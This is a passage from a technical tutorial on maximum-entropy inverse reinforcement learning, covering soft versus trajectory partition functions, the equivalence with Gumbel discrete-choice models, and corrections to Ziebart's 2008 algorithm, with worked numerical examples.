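The first row fits a chooser that occasionally makes mistakes and doesn't allow for them. In the second row, the chooser knows that it will sometimes pick the wrong action in B, so it avoids B. In the third row, the later randomness is worth having, either because the chooser likes it or because it reflects hidden payoffs that the chooser will see in time to use them.

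The soft rule is therefore a poor model of mistakes in the everyday sense. Adding a bad option to a state always raises the state's soft value, if only slightly, so the chooser never avoids a state because it might choose badly there. Gleave and Toyer's description of suboptimal actions as random mistakes fits the choice probabilities within a state better than it fits how soft values account for future choices.

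Using the wrong rule biases the inferred reward. Suppose the chooser follows the soft rule and continues 57.8 per cent of the time. An observer who fits the hard rule at τ = 1 infers from these odds of 1.37 to 1 that continuing brings 0.313 more than stopping. The observer mistakes the value of having a choice in B for a reward for going there.

A separate problem with Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method is that it drops the partition function when comparing candidate rewards, treating it as the same for all of them. In a softmax model, the partition function depends on the reward. Adding 1 to every reward raises every Q⋆ and every partition function but leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If the partition function is dropped, the data look more probable under the higher reward.

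Ziebart and colleagues object to the hard rule mainly because it can give equally good routes different probabilities. In their example, one of three equally good routes has its own road, while the other two share a first road and then split. The hard rule divides the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the others get 25 per cent each. The soft rule gives each route a third, because the shared road leads to a choice between two equal options, which raises its soft value by τ log 2. The two rules differ however low the temperature, because the routes are equally good at every temperature.

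Their taxi data modestly favour the soft rule. They fitted both models to Pittsburgh trips and then predicted 7,403 other trips from their starting points and destinations. The most likely route under the soft model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 77.3 per cent for the hard model. The average log probability of a route was −6.85 under the soft model and −7.91 under the hard one, so the soft model typically gave the real route almost three times as much probability. Part of the gap in probability may arise because they fitted the soft model within a limited class of reasonably good routes, and a model that spreads its probability over fewer routes can give more to each.

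Giving equal routes equal probabilities can also be wrong. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most drivers would regard them as one route, and the hard rule's 50 per cent for the separate road is the better prediction. This is the red bus and blue bus problem over several steps. Under the soft rule, every distinct continuation in the model adds to a state's value, so how a modeller divides a road network into segments can affect the predicted traffic.

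### Adding up the identity along a trajectory

The probability of a trajectory depends on the probabilities of all its actions, so it is natural to add their logarithms. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the identity for each step is

τ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

When one adds these up, each V in the middle of the trajectory appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the process ends with a value of zero, the result is

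τ log (probability of the path) = total reward − V(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state. In the two-state example, continuing and taking the low reward has a total reward of 0 and a log probability of −1.862, or a probability of 0.155. Stopping at once and continuing to the high reward both bring 1, and both have a probability of 0.422. Under the hard rule these two paths would have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.366. For any given start, the soft rule thus ranks whole paths by reward alone, and exp(V(s₀)/τ) does for paths what Z(s) does for actions, a fact that the next section develops.

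Discounting breaks the cancellation. The value of the next state now enters with a weight of γ, so each state in the middle of the path leaves behind −(1 − γ)V(s), and the log probability depends on which states the path visits as well as on its rewards. Multiplying the identity for step t by γᵗ restores the cancellation:

Σₜ γᵗ τ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) − V(s₀)

The right-hand side is now the discounted return minus the value at the start, but the left-hand side is no longer τ times the log probability of the path. Gleave and Toyer exponentiate the weighted sum of log probabilities, multiply it by the probabilities of the start and the transitions, and call the result a discounted likelihood. They note that it isn't a proper probability distribution. At γ = 0.9 in the two-state example, the discounted likelihoods of the three paths add up to 1.033. The actual probability of the path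 to the high reward is e ≈ 2.718 times that of the path to the low one, because a chooser who has reached B compares immediate rewards of 1 and 0. Using the discounted returns of 0.9 and 0 instead would give a ratio of only 2.460.

Published work sometimes treats the two quantities as interchangeable. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) looked for the best order in which to show demonstrations to a learner. They ranked demonstrations once by discounted return and once by the product of the action probabilities, treating both as measures of the same likelihood. The rankings can disagree because of discounting and because the demonstrations began in states with different values of V(s₀). The choice of ranking made little difference in their tests. On three grid mazes, both orders left errors roughly half as large as a random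 order did.

With chance in the dynamics, the identity contains the expected value of the next state, while the trajectory contains the state that actually came up. Define the luck of a step as V(sₜ₊₁) minus what V(sₜ₊₁) was expected to be, given the state and action at step t. Without discounting, the sum becomes

τ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = total reward − V(s₀) − total luck

Suppose that continuing from A reaches B only half the time and otherwise ends the process with no reward. Continuing is then worth 0.657, V(A) falls to 1.536, and the chooser continues with probability 0.415. A chooser who continues, reaches B and takes the high reward collects 1, the same as by stopping, but the product of its action probabilities is 0.303, against 0.585 for stopping. The products differ because reaching B is worth 0.657 more than continuing was worth in A, and the chooser couldn't count on that gain when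 deciding in A. The probability of the whole trajectory is even lower because it also includes the one-half chance of reaching B.

When the next state is random, its value differs from the expected value by an amount that averages to zero, so the identity still holds in expectation over next states. *Trust-PCL* (2017) states the discounted version in this form, with an extra term for staying close to an earlier policy. Nachum and colleagues built a learning algorithm on the identity, summed over short stretches of experience. The algorithm adjusts estimates of π and V until the two sides are equal. Because the identity holds for every action, the experience can come from old policies or from demonstrations. However, the algorithm squares the difference between the two sides, and the square of the random variation doesn't average to zero. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that this biases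 the estimates when the dynamics are random.

### When the econometric and machine learning models coincide

Kang turns the agreement between the two accounts of random choice into a theorem. Fix the states, a finite set of actions, the dynamics, the reward and a discount factor below 1. One chooser maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + ε(a), where it sees the hidden payoffs ε before acting. The other has no hidden payoffs and maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) plus τ times the entropy of its policy. If the hidden payoffs are independent Gumbel draws for every action and every step, with scale τ and mean zero, the two choosers have the same Q and the same policy. From the same starting state, they also produce every trajectory with the same probability. (Kang sets τ to 1.)

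The two choosers are equivalent because both satisfy the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, call the equivalence a folk theorem and credit Ermon and colleagues with first observing it in 2015.

Independence over time is the condition most likely to fail with real people. If Harold Zurcher keeps an old engine because it runs unusually smoothly, it will probably still run smoothly next month. The theorem requires the hidden payoff he sees each month to be independent of earlier ones, so once the mileage is known, his past decisions don't help predict his next one. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that researchers make it mainly to keep the computation manageable. Some methods allow hidden payoffs to persist, but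 they remain burdensome.

In an endless process, the mean of the hidden payoffs does not affect choice probabilities, because it shifts every action value equally. It can matter when some actions end the process, because the chooser collects no more hidden payoffs afterwards. In the two-state example, Gumbel payoffs with their usual mean of 0.577 raise the value of continuing to 1.890 and its probability from 0.578 to 0.709, since only continuing leads to another draw. An econometrician who does not subtract the mean would therefore infer a different reward from the same choices.

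Even when all the conditions hold, researchers in the two fields tend to have different goals. According to Kang and colleagues, econometricians want the exact reward so that they can predict the effect of a new policy, and they accept strong assumptions to get it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often settle for any reward compatible with the behaviour.

How we interpret the randomness also matters if we want to help the chooser. Suppose a supervisor could make the chooser take the high reward every time it reaches B. If picking the low reward is a mistake, this raises the chooser's expected payoff in B from 0.731 to 1. If the chooser picks the low reward only when something the supervisor can't see makes it the better option, this lowers the expected payoff from 1.313 to 1, even though the choice record is the same in both cases.

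## Partition functions over whole trajectories, with and without chance

One can treat a whole sequence of decisions as a single softmax choice whose options are complete trajectories. The value of each option is its total reward, R(ξ), and the sum that normalises the probabilities is the trajectory partition function:

Z_path(s) = Σ_ξ exp(R(ξ)/τ)

The sum covers every trajectory that starts in s and runs to the end of the process, as in the taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues. In the two-state example at τ = 1, the three trajectories have total rewards of 1, 1 and 0, so Z_path(A) = e + e + 1 = 6.437. The soft Bellman equations gave the same number for Z(A) without listing the trajectories.

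### Why the two sums agree

Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting. Every trajectory from s then consists of a first action a followed by a trajectory from the next state s′. Its total reward is r(s,a) plus the reward of the rest, and the exponential turns that sum into a product. Grouping the trajectories by their first action gives

Z_path(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)/τ) Z_path(s′)

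The soft Bellman equations give the same recursion, because exp(Q(s,a)/τ) = exp(r(s,a)/τ) exp(V(s′)/τ) and the last factor is Z(s′). Both quantities equal 1 where the process ends, so working backwards from there shows that they agree in every state. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) derives the recursion by splitting trajectories in this way.

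The recursion takes much less computation than summing over every trajectory. Twenty two-way choices in a row make more than a million trajectories, but if there are only two possible states at each step, the recursion needs at most 40 sums of two terms each.

Rahme and Adams also use a standard result from physics, that the derivative of log Z_path with respect to β = 1/τ is the average total reward. In the two-state example, log Z_path(A) = log(2e^β + 1), and its derivative at β = 1 is 0.845, the expected reward found earlier. Rahme and Adams call this average the value function, so their "value" leaves out the entropy bonus that V includes. The rest of V(A), 1.017, is the entropy of the distribution over the three trajectories.

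An observer can also use ratios of trajectory sums to guess where somebody is going. Suppose a driver has travelled from x to y on the way to an unknown destination g. The probability of that stretch, given g, is the exponentiated reward of the stretch times Z(y→g)/Z(x→g), where each Z sums over all routes between two places. The reward of the stretch is the same for every destination, so the observer only has to multiply each destination's prior probability by its ratio. A destination becomes more likely if the driver's progress has raised its soft value more than it has raised the others'. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) give this formula in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and credit the idea to Ziebart and colleagues.

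With discounting, the two sums no longer agree, because the soft Bellman equations use Z(s′) raised to the power γ, and a power of a sum is not the sum of the powers. Discounting also broke the formula for path probabilities in the previous section.

### Two ways to include chance

When the next state is random, the trajectory partition function weights each trajectory by p(ξ), the product of the transition probabilities along it:

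Z_path(s) = Σ_ξ p(ξ) exp(R(ξ)/τ)

Splitting off the first step as before gives

Z_path(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s,a)/τ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) Z_path(s′)

Let V_path = τ log Z_path. The value of an action in this trajectory model is then

r(s,a) + τ log Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) exp(V_path(s′)/τ)

The soft Bellman equations instead use

r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

with γ = 1 here. The second version is the causal model, after the causal entropy in the title of Gleave and Toyer's primer. The trajectory model takes the ordinary average of the next states' partition functions. The causal model averages their logarithms, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean, and the two are equal only if every possible next state has the same value. So the trajectory model puts a higher value on actions with uncertain results.

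Suppose a chooser can take either a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. In the causal model, both options are worth 1, and the chooser gambles with probability 0.5 at any temperature. In the trajectory model at τ = 1, the gamble is worth log((e² + 1)/2) = 1.434, and the chooser takes it with probability 0.607.

| Temperature | Gamble's value, trajectory model | Probability of gambling, trajectory model | Probability of gambling, causal model |
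|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.827 | 0.965 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.434 | 0.607 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.050 | 0.501 | 0.5 |

A low temperature normally means that the chooser rarely picks the worse option. In the trajectory model, it also moves the gamble's value towards that of its best outcome, so the probability of gambling approaches 1 as τ falls to zero, even if the sure reward is 1.9.

The choice of model affects what an observer infers. If somebody takes the gamble half the time, an observer who fits the trajectory model at τ = 1 concludes that they dislike the gamble by 0.434, when they may only be indifferent to risk.

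### Treating luck as a choice

The probabilities of the trajectories show where the extra value comes from. At τ = 1, the sure reward has weight e = 2.718, gambling and winning has weight e²/2 = 3.695, and gambling and losing has weight 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.393, 0.534 and 0.072. Given that the chooser gambles, the probability of winning is 88 per cent, although the coin is fair. No policy can produce these probabilities, because even someone who always gambles wins only half the time.

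The transition probability enters the formula in the same way as a reward, since p exp(R/τ) = exp((R + τ log p)/τ). The formula therefore treats winning as an option that the chooser can select, with a reward of 2 − log 2, or about 1.307. Gleave and Toyer call the subtracted term a "log cost". Rahme and Adams also object that the formula encourages bets on unlikely but profitable transitions.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A safe path reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps. A shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. Without discounting and at τ = 1, the safe path has weight e, the successful shortcut e/2, and the failed shortcut practically zero. The trajectory model therefore predicts that the chooser takes the shortcut a third of the time, although its average reward is −49.5. Changing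 the −100 to minus a million would make practically no difference. Discounting makes the shortcut more likely because the safe path's reward comes later, and Gleave and Toyer point out that with a small enough γ the shortcut becomes more likely than the safe path.

Ziebart and colleagues reached the formula by approximating a different distribution, in which the result of every action is fixed first and the chooser then makes a softmax choice among the trajectories that remain possible. That distribution is generally intractable to compute, so they assumed that chance has a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same whichever results are fixed. In the gamble, the partition function is e + e² = 10.107 if the coin is going to land well and e + 1 = 3.718 if it isn't, so the second assumption fails badly. Without that assumption, the chooser gambles with probability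 0.5 overall, but 73 per cent of the time when the coin will land well and 27 per cent when it won't, so the distribution being approximated already describes somebody who knows the result in advance.

### What causal entropy leaves out

The trajectory model maximises a quantity of its own. Let P be any distribution over trajectories. By the same argument as for a single choice,

V_path(s) = max over P of { expected R(ξ) − τ × (divergence of P from p) }

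where the divergence is Σ_ξ P(ξ) log(P(ξ)/p(ξ)). This divergence has two parts. One is minus the entropy of the actions, which gives the usual bonus for randomising. The other measures how far the transition probabilities under P depart from the real ones. The chooser can in effect load the coin, provided that it pays for doing so. Loading it from 0.5 to 0.881 raises the expected reward of the gamble to 1.762 and incurs a penalty of 0.328, which leaves 1.434.

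The causal model requires P to use the real transition probabilities, so the second part is always zero. What remains is the expected reward plus τ times the causal entropy:

H = expected value of −Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

This is the randomness of each action given what the chooser knew when taking it. Maximising expected reward plus τH leads to the soft Bellman equations, as an earlier section showed, and the gamble is again worth 1.

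Two other entropies resemble the causal entropy but give different results. The first is the entropy of the whole trajectory, which is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. With the coin held fair, a bonus for this total adds log 2 to the gamble's value, so the chooser gambles two thirds of the time. Gleave and Toyer warn that this bonus biases choices towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The second is the ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones. An observer who sees that the chooser ended up with 2 or 0 knows that it gambled, and one who sees that it ended up with 1 knows that it played safe. Because the later state reveals the action, this entropy is zero however randomly the chooser behaves.

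Snoswell and colleagues give the trajectory model a firmer basis than the original argument did. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrations' averages for certain features, such as miles of motorway, they find the one closest to the dynamics by the divergence above. The solution is exactly p(ξ) exp(R(ξ)/τ)/Z_path with τ = 1. The derivation is rigorous, but the distributions it considers include some that no policy could produce. It therefore shows which problem the formula solves, but the formula still doesn't realistically describe somebody facing a fair coin.

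Rahme and Adams found another way to get a realistic policy, by replacing each state with a probability distribution over states. This makes the dynamics deterministic but the number of states infinite. They then approximated the result with an equation that takes a geometric mean of the next states' partition functions. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the undiscounted soft Bellman equation, apart from a constant penalty per step.

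### Could the chooser simply like risk?

The trajectory model could be defended on the grounds that some people like to gamble. Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, and τ log E[exp(X/τ)] is the sure amount that somebody with utility exp(x/τ) would accept in exchange for a gamble X. This utility function curves upwards, so that person prefers a gamble to receiving its average for certain. When the stakes are small compared with τ, the sure amount exceeds the average by about the variance of the gamble divided by 2τ. On this reading, the 0.434 in the example reflects a taste for risk rather than an error about luck.

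The defence works for the action probabilities but not for the trajectory probabilities, because liking risk doesn't change the odds of winning a gamble. A risk-lover who gambles with probability 0.607 wins in 30 per cent of all trials, but the trajectory model gives 53 per cent. The model's predictions make sense only if one combines the action probabilities from V_path with the real dynamics.

Even then, the temperature sets both how random the choices are and how much the chooser likes risk, so the model can't describe a consistent person who is indifferent to risk, or an erratic one who loves it. It can't describe risk aversion at all. The implied taste for risk also becomes extreme when the stakes are large. At τ = 1, for example, the chooser would turn down a sure reward of 9.3 for an even chance of 10 or nothing.

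An experimenter could test the defence by offering people gambles with the same average but different spreads. The causal model predicts that spread will not affect choice, while the trajectory model predicts that people will choose wider gambles more often. Even if people did prefer wider gambles, a model with a separate risk parameter would still be better than one that ties risk to temperature.

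### Linear equations for exp V

The trajectory sum has one large practical advantage. The ordinary Bellman equation contains a maximum and the soft one contains a logarithm of a sum, so neither is linear in V. But the recursion for Z_path only multiplies each next state's value by a known number and adds up the results. Let M be the matrix whose entry for s and s′ is the sum of p(s′|s,a) exp(r(s,a)/τ) over actions, and let w(s) be the same sum for transitions that end the process. Then

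Z_path = M Z_path + w

and the solution is (I − M)⁻¹w, where I is the identity matrix. In the two-state example, M has a single non-zero entry, a 1 for moving from A to B, and w is e in A and e + 1 in B. The solution is e + 1 in B and 2e + 1 in A, as before.

*Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) gives this equation for a process with an absorbing exit, with each action also weighted by its probability under a baseline policy. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it. It handles addition and multiplication best, and repeating these operations is enough to solve a linear equation.

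Emanuel Todorov introduced a class of problems in 2006 that are linear even with chance. They start from passive dynamics, which *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) defines as the transition probabilities in the absence of control, like the drift of a boat that nobody steers. The chooser sets the probabilities of the next state directly, instead of picking from a list of actions, and is penalized for their divergence from the passive ones. Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020), in *Jump Operator Planning*, give the solution, in which the chooser multiplies each passive probability by exp V of the next state and rescales the results to add up to one. Applied to the fair coin, this rule gives the 0.881 found above. So the trajectory model is right if the chooser can influence the odds and wrong otherwise.

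Ringstrom and colleagues extend Todorov's problems to states and actions, and do not let the controller change the dynamics. Their equation is then linear only if the dynamics are deterministic. With random dynamics they need a non-linear iteration, because the equation contains a geometric mean, which is not linear in the numbers it averages.

Discounting also makes the equation for Z nonlinear, because it raises Z(s′) to the power γ. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses Todorov's linear equation to treat the Schrödinger equation as a planning problem, and notes that discounting would break this connection.

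In a process with no exit, an undiscounted total usually makes no sense, so researchers maximise the average per step instead. The linear equation becomes Mz = λz, where z is exp(V/τ) up to a constant factor and λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. The best long-run average, per step, of reward minus the penalty for control is τ log λ. *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out that the power method finds z efficiently, by repeatedly multiplying a starting guess by M and rescaling it until the vector's direction settles. Researchers can also run such linear models backwards to recover rewards, which a later section covers.

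### When the sum is infinite

A trajectory sum can have infinitely many terms. The traveller of the previous section could go home for 0 or walk round the block in either direction for a reward of r and then choose again. There are 2ᵏ trajectories with k laps, and each has weight e^(kr) at τ = 1. The total is a geometric series:

Z = 1 + 2e^r + (2e^r)² + … = 1/(1 − 2e^r)

The series is finite only if 2e^r is below 1, so r must be below −log 2, or about −0.693. At r = −0.5, every lap has a negative reward, but the series still diverges because the number of trajectories, which doubles with each extra lap, grows faster than their weights shrink.

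The traveller's behaviour changes sharply near the threshold, from an average of 2.8 laps at r = −1 to 145 at r = −0.7. Beyond the threshold, the linear equation still has a solution, but it is meaningless. At r = −0.5 the solution is Z = −4.69, and a program that doesn't check the sign will use that value anyway.

In general, expanding (I − M)⁻¹w gives w + Mw + M²w + …, where the Mᵏ term covers the trajectories that make k moves before ending. If the process can eventually end from every state, the sum is finite for every starting state exactly when the spectral radius of M (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. For the traveller, M is the single number 2e^r. When the dynamics are deterministic, τ times the logarithm of the spectral radius is the highest average reward plus entropy bonus per step a chooser can get by never leaving. The sum diverges when that average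 is zero or more, which means that staying for ever is at least as good as going home.

Rahme and Adams guarantee convergence by subtracting a fixed penalty from every step. If no reward before the end is positive and no state has more than d actions, any penalty above τ log d is enough. The traveller has three actions, so this rule gives a penalty above 1.099, although the actual threshold is 0.693. Weighting every action by a uniform baseline policy has much the same effect, because it multiplies each step's weight by 1/d. But these remedies change the behaviour the model predicts. With a uniform baseline and r = −1, the traveller's average number of laps falls from 2.8 to 0.3.

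Discounting does not make a divergent trajectory sum converge, although Ziebart and colleagues write that the sum always converges with discounted rewards. At γ = 0.9 and r = −1, the discounted return of any trajectory is at least −10, so each trajectory has a weight of at least e⁻¹⁰. There are infinitely many trajectories, so the sum of their weights is infinite. The soft Bellman equation with the same discount has the finite solution V = 1.080. Convergence is guaranteed for the recursion, but with discounting the recursion no longer computes a sum over trajectories.

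Ziebart and colleagues note that when every demonstration ends after finitely many steps, the rewards that best fit the data must give a finite partition function. A search for those rewards can still pass through reward values for which the partition function diverges.

### Correcting the 2008 algorithm

Fitting a reward to demonstrations requires calculating how often the model visits each state. The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 does this in two passes. The backward pass computes partition functions and turns them into action probabilities. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those action probabilities and the real dynamics to calculate the probability of being in each state at each step.

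Snoswell and colleagues showed that the result doesn't match the trajectory model when the dynamics are random, and Ziebart confirmed to them that the algorithm is approximate. In their counterexample, the starting state is random and every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass then gives all states the same frequency, while the trajectory model gives states with higher rewards a higher frequency. With two states with rewards 1 and 0, trajectories of a fixed length and τ = 1, the model puts the chooser in the better state with probability 0.731 at every step, even before its first action. The algorithm gives 0.5. A revised version from 2010 has the same flaw.

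The algorithm's frequencies are wrong for the model, but they are the ones that would really occur, since nobody can influence where such a process goes. By combining the model's action probabilities with the real dynamics, the 2008 algorithm did roughly what the defence based on risk requires. However, these frequencies don't correspond to the likelihood that the algorithm is supposed to maximise.

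The corrected algorithm also makes two passes, but both add up trajectory weights. The forward pass finds the total weight of all partial trajectories that reach a state at a given step, and the backward pass finds the total weight of all ways to continue from there. Their product, divided by the partition function, is the probability of being in that state at that step. For state B in the two-state example, it is 1 × (e + 1)/6.437 = 0.578, the probability of continuing from A. The basic version is slow when demonstrations differ in length, because its running time then grows with the square of the longest length. Snoswell and colleagues avoided this by padding the shorter demonstrations with visits to a dummy state, which made the program about 10 times faster on a small test problem and about 100 times faster on a larger one.

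They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a simulated four-by-four grid on which a walker may slip. Each algorithm learned a reward from 50 demonstrations by an optimal walker. They scored each learned reward by finding the best policy for it and adding up, over all states, how far that policy's true value fell short of the optimum. The average total shortfall was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 version and 596.7 for the 2010 version.

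More demonstrations did not bring the exact algorithm's error down to zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to the demonstrations, because even an optimal walker reached the goal in only about 82 per cent of attempts. When they removed the failed attempts, the error disappeared. This fits the objection that the trajectory model treats outcomes as partly chosen. A walker who slips into a hole then looks like one who partly wanted to be there, so the model does best on data without unlucky failures. The tests did not include the causal model, which should be able to use the failed attempts as they are.

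Snoswell and colleagues also fitted route preferences to taxi trips in Porto, using 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing. Their algorithm predicted routes better than a rule that always takes the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than both, and its predicted routes overlapped with the real ones about a tenth as much. This is hard to reconcile with the 78.8 per cent overlap in Pittsburgh. Random transitions can't explain the difference on a road network. A more likely explanation is that the Pittsburgh team considered only reasonably good routes, which kept most loops out of the sum, while the published algorithm includes every route up to a fixed length.

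## Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

An observer who knows the dynamics but not the reward can try out candidate rewards and keep the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. The usual way to organise the search is to write the reward as a formula with adjustable weights:

r(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a) = Σₖ θₖ φₖ(s,a)

The features φₖ are known quantities, such as the miles of motorway in a road segment, and the weights θₖ are unknown. A trajectory's total reward is θ · f(ξ), where f(ξ) is the vector of its feature totals. The temperature is 1 throughout this section, since any other temperature would only rescale the weights.

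### Observed totals minus expected totals

With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, a trajectory has probability exp(θ · f(ξ))/Z(θ), where Z is the trajectory partition function. If f̄ is the average of the feature totals over the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = θ · f̄ − log Z(θ)

The first term alone would favour ever larger rewards for whatever the demonstrators did. The second term counters it, because raising a weight also raises the reward of trajectories that nobody took. Differentiating log Z gives

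∂ log Z/∂θₖ = (1/Z) Σ_ξ fₖ(ξ) exp(θ · f(ξ)) = the expected total of feature k under the model

so the gradient of L is the observed total of each feature minus the total that the model expects. At the best weights, the two are equal.

In the two-state example, suppose the chooser gets a prize of size θ for stopping in A or for taking the high reward in B, and the observer doesn't know θ. In 100 recorded runs, the chooser stopped 50 times, took the high reward 30 times and took the low reward, worth 0, 20 times, for an average of 0.8 prizes per run. Under the model, Z = 2e^θ + 1 and the expected number of prizes per run is 2e^θ/(2e^θ + 1). At θ = 1 this is 0.845, which is above 0.8, so the observer should lower θ. The two averages match at θ = log 2 = 0.693, where the model predicts 40 stops, 40 high rewards and 20 low ones. The model then matches the total number of prizes but not the recorded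 split between stops and high rewards, because both prizes have the same weight θ.

When outcomes are random or rewards are discounted, the observer can work with one choice at a time, using log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s,a) is π(a|s). Gleave and Toyer apply this repeatedly along the process and find that ∂V(s)/∂θₖ is the chooser's expected discounted total of feature k from s onwards. For each recorded choice, the gradient of log π(a|s) is therefore the expected total after taking action a minus the expected total before choosing.

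### When feature matching is exact

These choice-by-choice gradients add up to "observed minus expected totals" only under certain conditions. One is that the choice at step t has weight γᵗ, so that the sum telescopes. These weights give the discounted likelihood from an earlier section instead of the ordinary one. At γ = 0.9, the 100 runs give θ = 0.689 with the weights and 0.669 without them. If the model is right, both estimates approach the true value as runs accumulate, but the weighted version wastes data because a choice made 50 steps into a trajectory counts only 0.005 times as much as the first.

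Gleave and Toyer also assume a finite horizon. If the process continues after the record ends at step T, the sum has a leftover term, γᵀ times the soft value of the last state.

The remaining condition is that transitions in the demonstrations occur exactly as often as the dynamics predict, which a finite sample rarely achieves. Suppose that continuing from A reaches B half the time, but 7 of 10 people who continue get there. At θ = 1 a person in B wins the prize with probability 0.731, so the two extra arrivals add about 1.5 prizes to the count. Feature matching treats these extra prizes as evidence of a larger θ, even though the extra arrivals were due to chance. The choice-by-choice gradient doesn't, because it compares each choice with what the chooser could expect at the time. This kind of variation averages out in large samples, but Ziebart and colleagues mention in a footnote that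 removing it would make better use of limited data.

The trajectory model of the previous section needs none of these conditions. Snoswell and colleagues derive the same gradient for it with random dynamics and discounted features, but the expected totals in that gradient are computed with the model's distorted odds.

### Why linear rewards give a single peak

log Z(θ) is a log-sum-exp of linear functions of θ, so it is convex and L is concave. Any local maximum of L is therefore a global maximum. The second derivative of L is minus the variance of the feature total. At the best θ, this variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per run, so 100 runs give θ a standard error of 1/√16 = 0.25. A prize worth 1 is therefore still consistent with the data.

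For the causal model, V(s₀) is the largest total of expected reward and entropy that any policy can get. For a fixed policy, this total is a linear function of θ plus a constant, and the maximum of such functions is convex. Total reward is linear in θ, so total reward minus V(s₀) is concave. When transitions are random, the ordinary likelihood of a finite sample also includes, for each transition, the difference between the expected and actual soft value of the next state. Both values are convex in θ, but their difference may not be concave, so the likelihood may not be either. In practice this seldom seems to matter. Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, write that linear rewards almost always give a concave likelihood.

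A concave function can still have no maximum. If the chooser had won a prize in all 100 runs, the gradient would be positive at every θ and the estimate would grow without limit. One remedy is to let the expected total differ from the observed one by a small margin. Ziebart and colleagues note that this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty proportional to the size of the weights. With a margin of 0.01, the estimate would be 3.90. The function can also be flat in some directions, so that several rewards fit the data equally well. A later section takes up the separate question of whether a fitted reward is the true one.

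If the reward is a neural network, the gradient has the same form, with the derivative of the reward in place of the features. However, the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak.

### The same problem as entropy maximisation

Ziebart and colleagues came to this likelihood from another direction. Many policies can produce the same feature totals, and they wanted the one that assumes the least beyond those totals. In the causal version, the problem is to maximise the causal entropy H(π) subject to the constraint that the policy's expected totals equal f̄. Giving each constraint a Lagrange multiplier θₖ turns the objective into

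H(π) + θ · (expected totals under π − f̄)

For fixed θ, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on π is expected reward plus entropy, with θ as the reward weights. The softmax policy maximises this part, and the maximum is V(s₀). The Lagrangian then equals V(s₀) − θ · f̄, which is −L(θ), and the dual problem is to minimise this over θ. Maximising the likelihood is therefore the dual of maximising entropy under the feature constraints, and the reward weights are the multipliers on those constraints.

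In the example, the 40/40/20 split has the highest entropy, 1.055, of all splits that win a prize in 80 per cent of runs. The average log-likelihood at θ = 0.693 is the negative of that entropy, −1.055. The recorded 50/30/20 split also wins a prize in 80 per cent of runs, but its entropy is lower, at 1.030.

The duality gives two reasons to care about feature matching. First, Gleave and Toyer cite a result that the maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest expected log loss if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that meet the constraints. Second, a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstrator earns the same expected reward under any weights, an argument that goes back to work by Abbeel and Ng in 2004. If the prize is worth 5, the demonstrator and the fitted policy both collect 4 per run, even though the observer thinks the prize is worth 0.693. This guarantee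 holds only while the dynamics stay the same.

### Backward pass, forward pass, gradient step

The standard algorithm starts from a guess for θ and repeats three steps.

1. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equations for the current θ, from the last step to the first, which gives the soft values and the softmax policy.
2. The forward pass finds the probability Dₜ(s) of being in each state at each step. It begins with the starting probabilities and applies Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ Dₜ(s) π(a|s) p(s′|s,a).
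3. The gradient step computes the expected totals, Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ Σₐ Dₜ(s) π(a|s) φ(s,a), subtracts them from f̄, and adds a multiple of the difference to θ.

At θ = 1 in the two-state example, the backward pass gives V(B) = 1.313 and V(A) = 1.862, as before. The forward pass gives a probability of 0.578 that the chooser reaches B, so the expected number of prizes is 0.422 + 0.578 × 0.731 = 0.845. The gradient is −0.045, and a step of that size moves θ to 0.955. Near the peak, each such step closes only about a sixth of the remaining gap. Dividing the gradient by the variance of the feature total converges much faster, taking θ from 1 to 0.660 and then to 0.693.

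This is the forward pass of the 2008 algorithm, which is exact for the causal model even when the dynamics are random.

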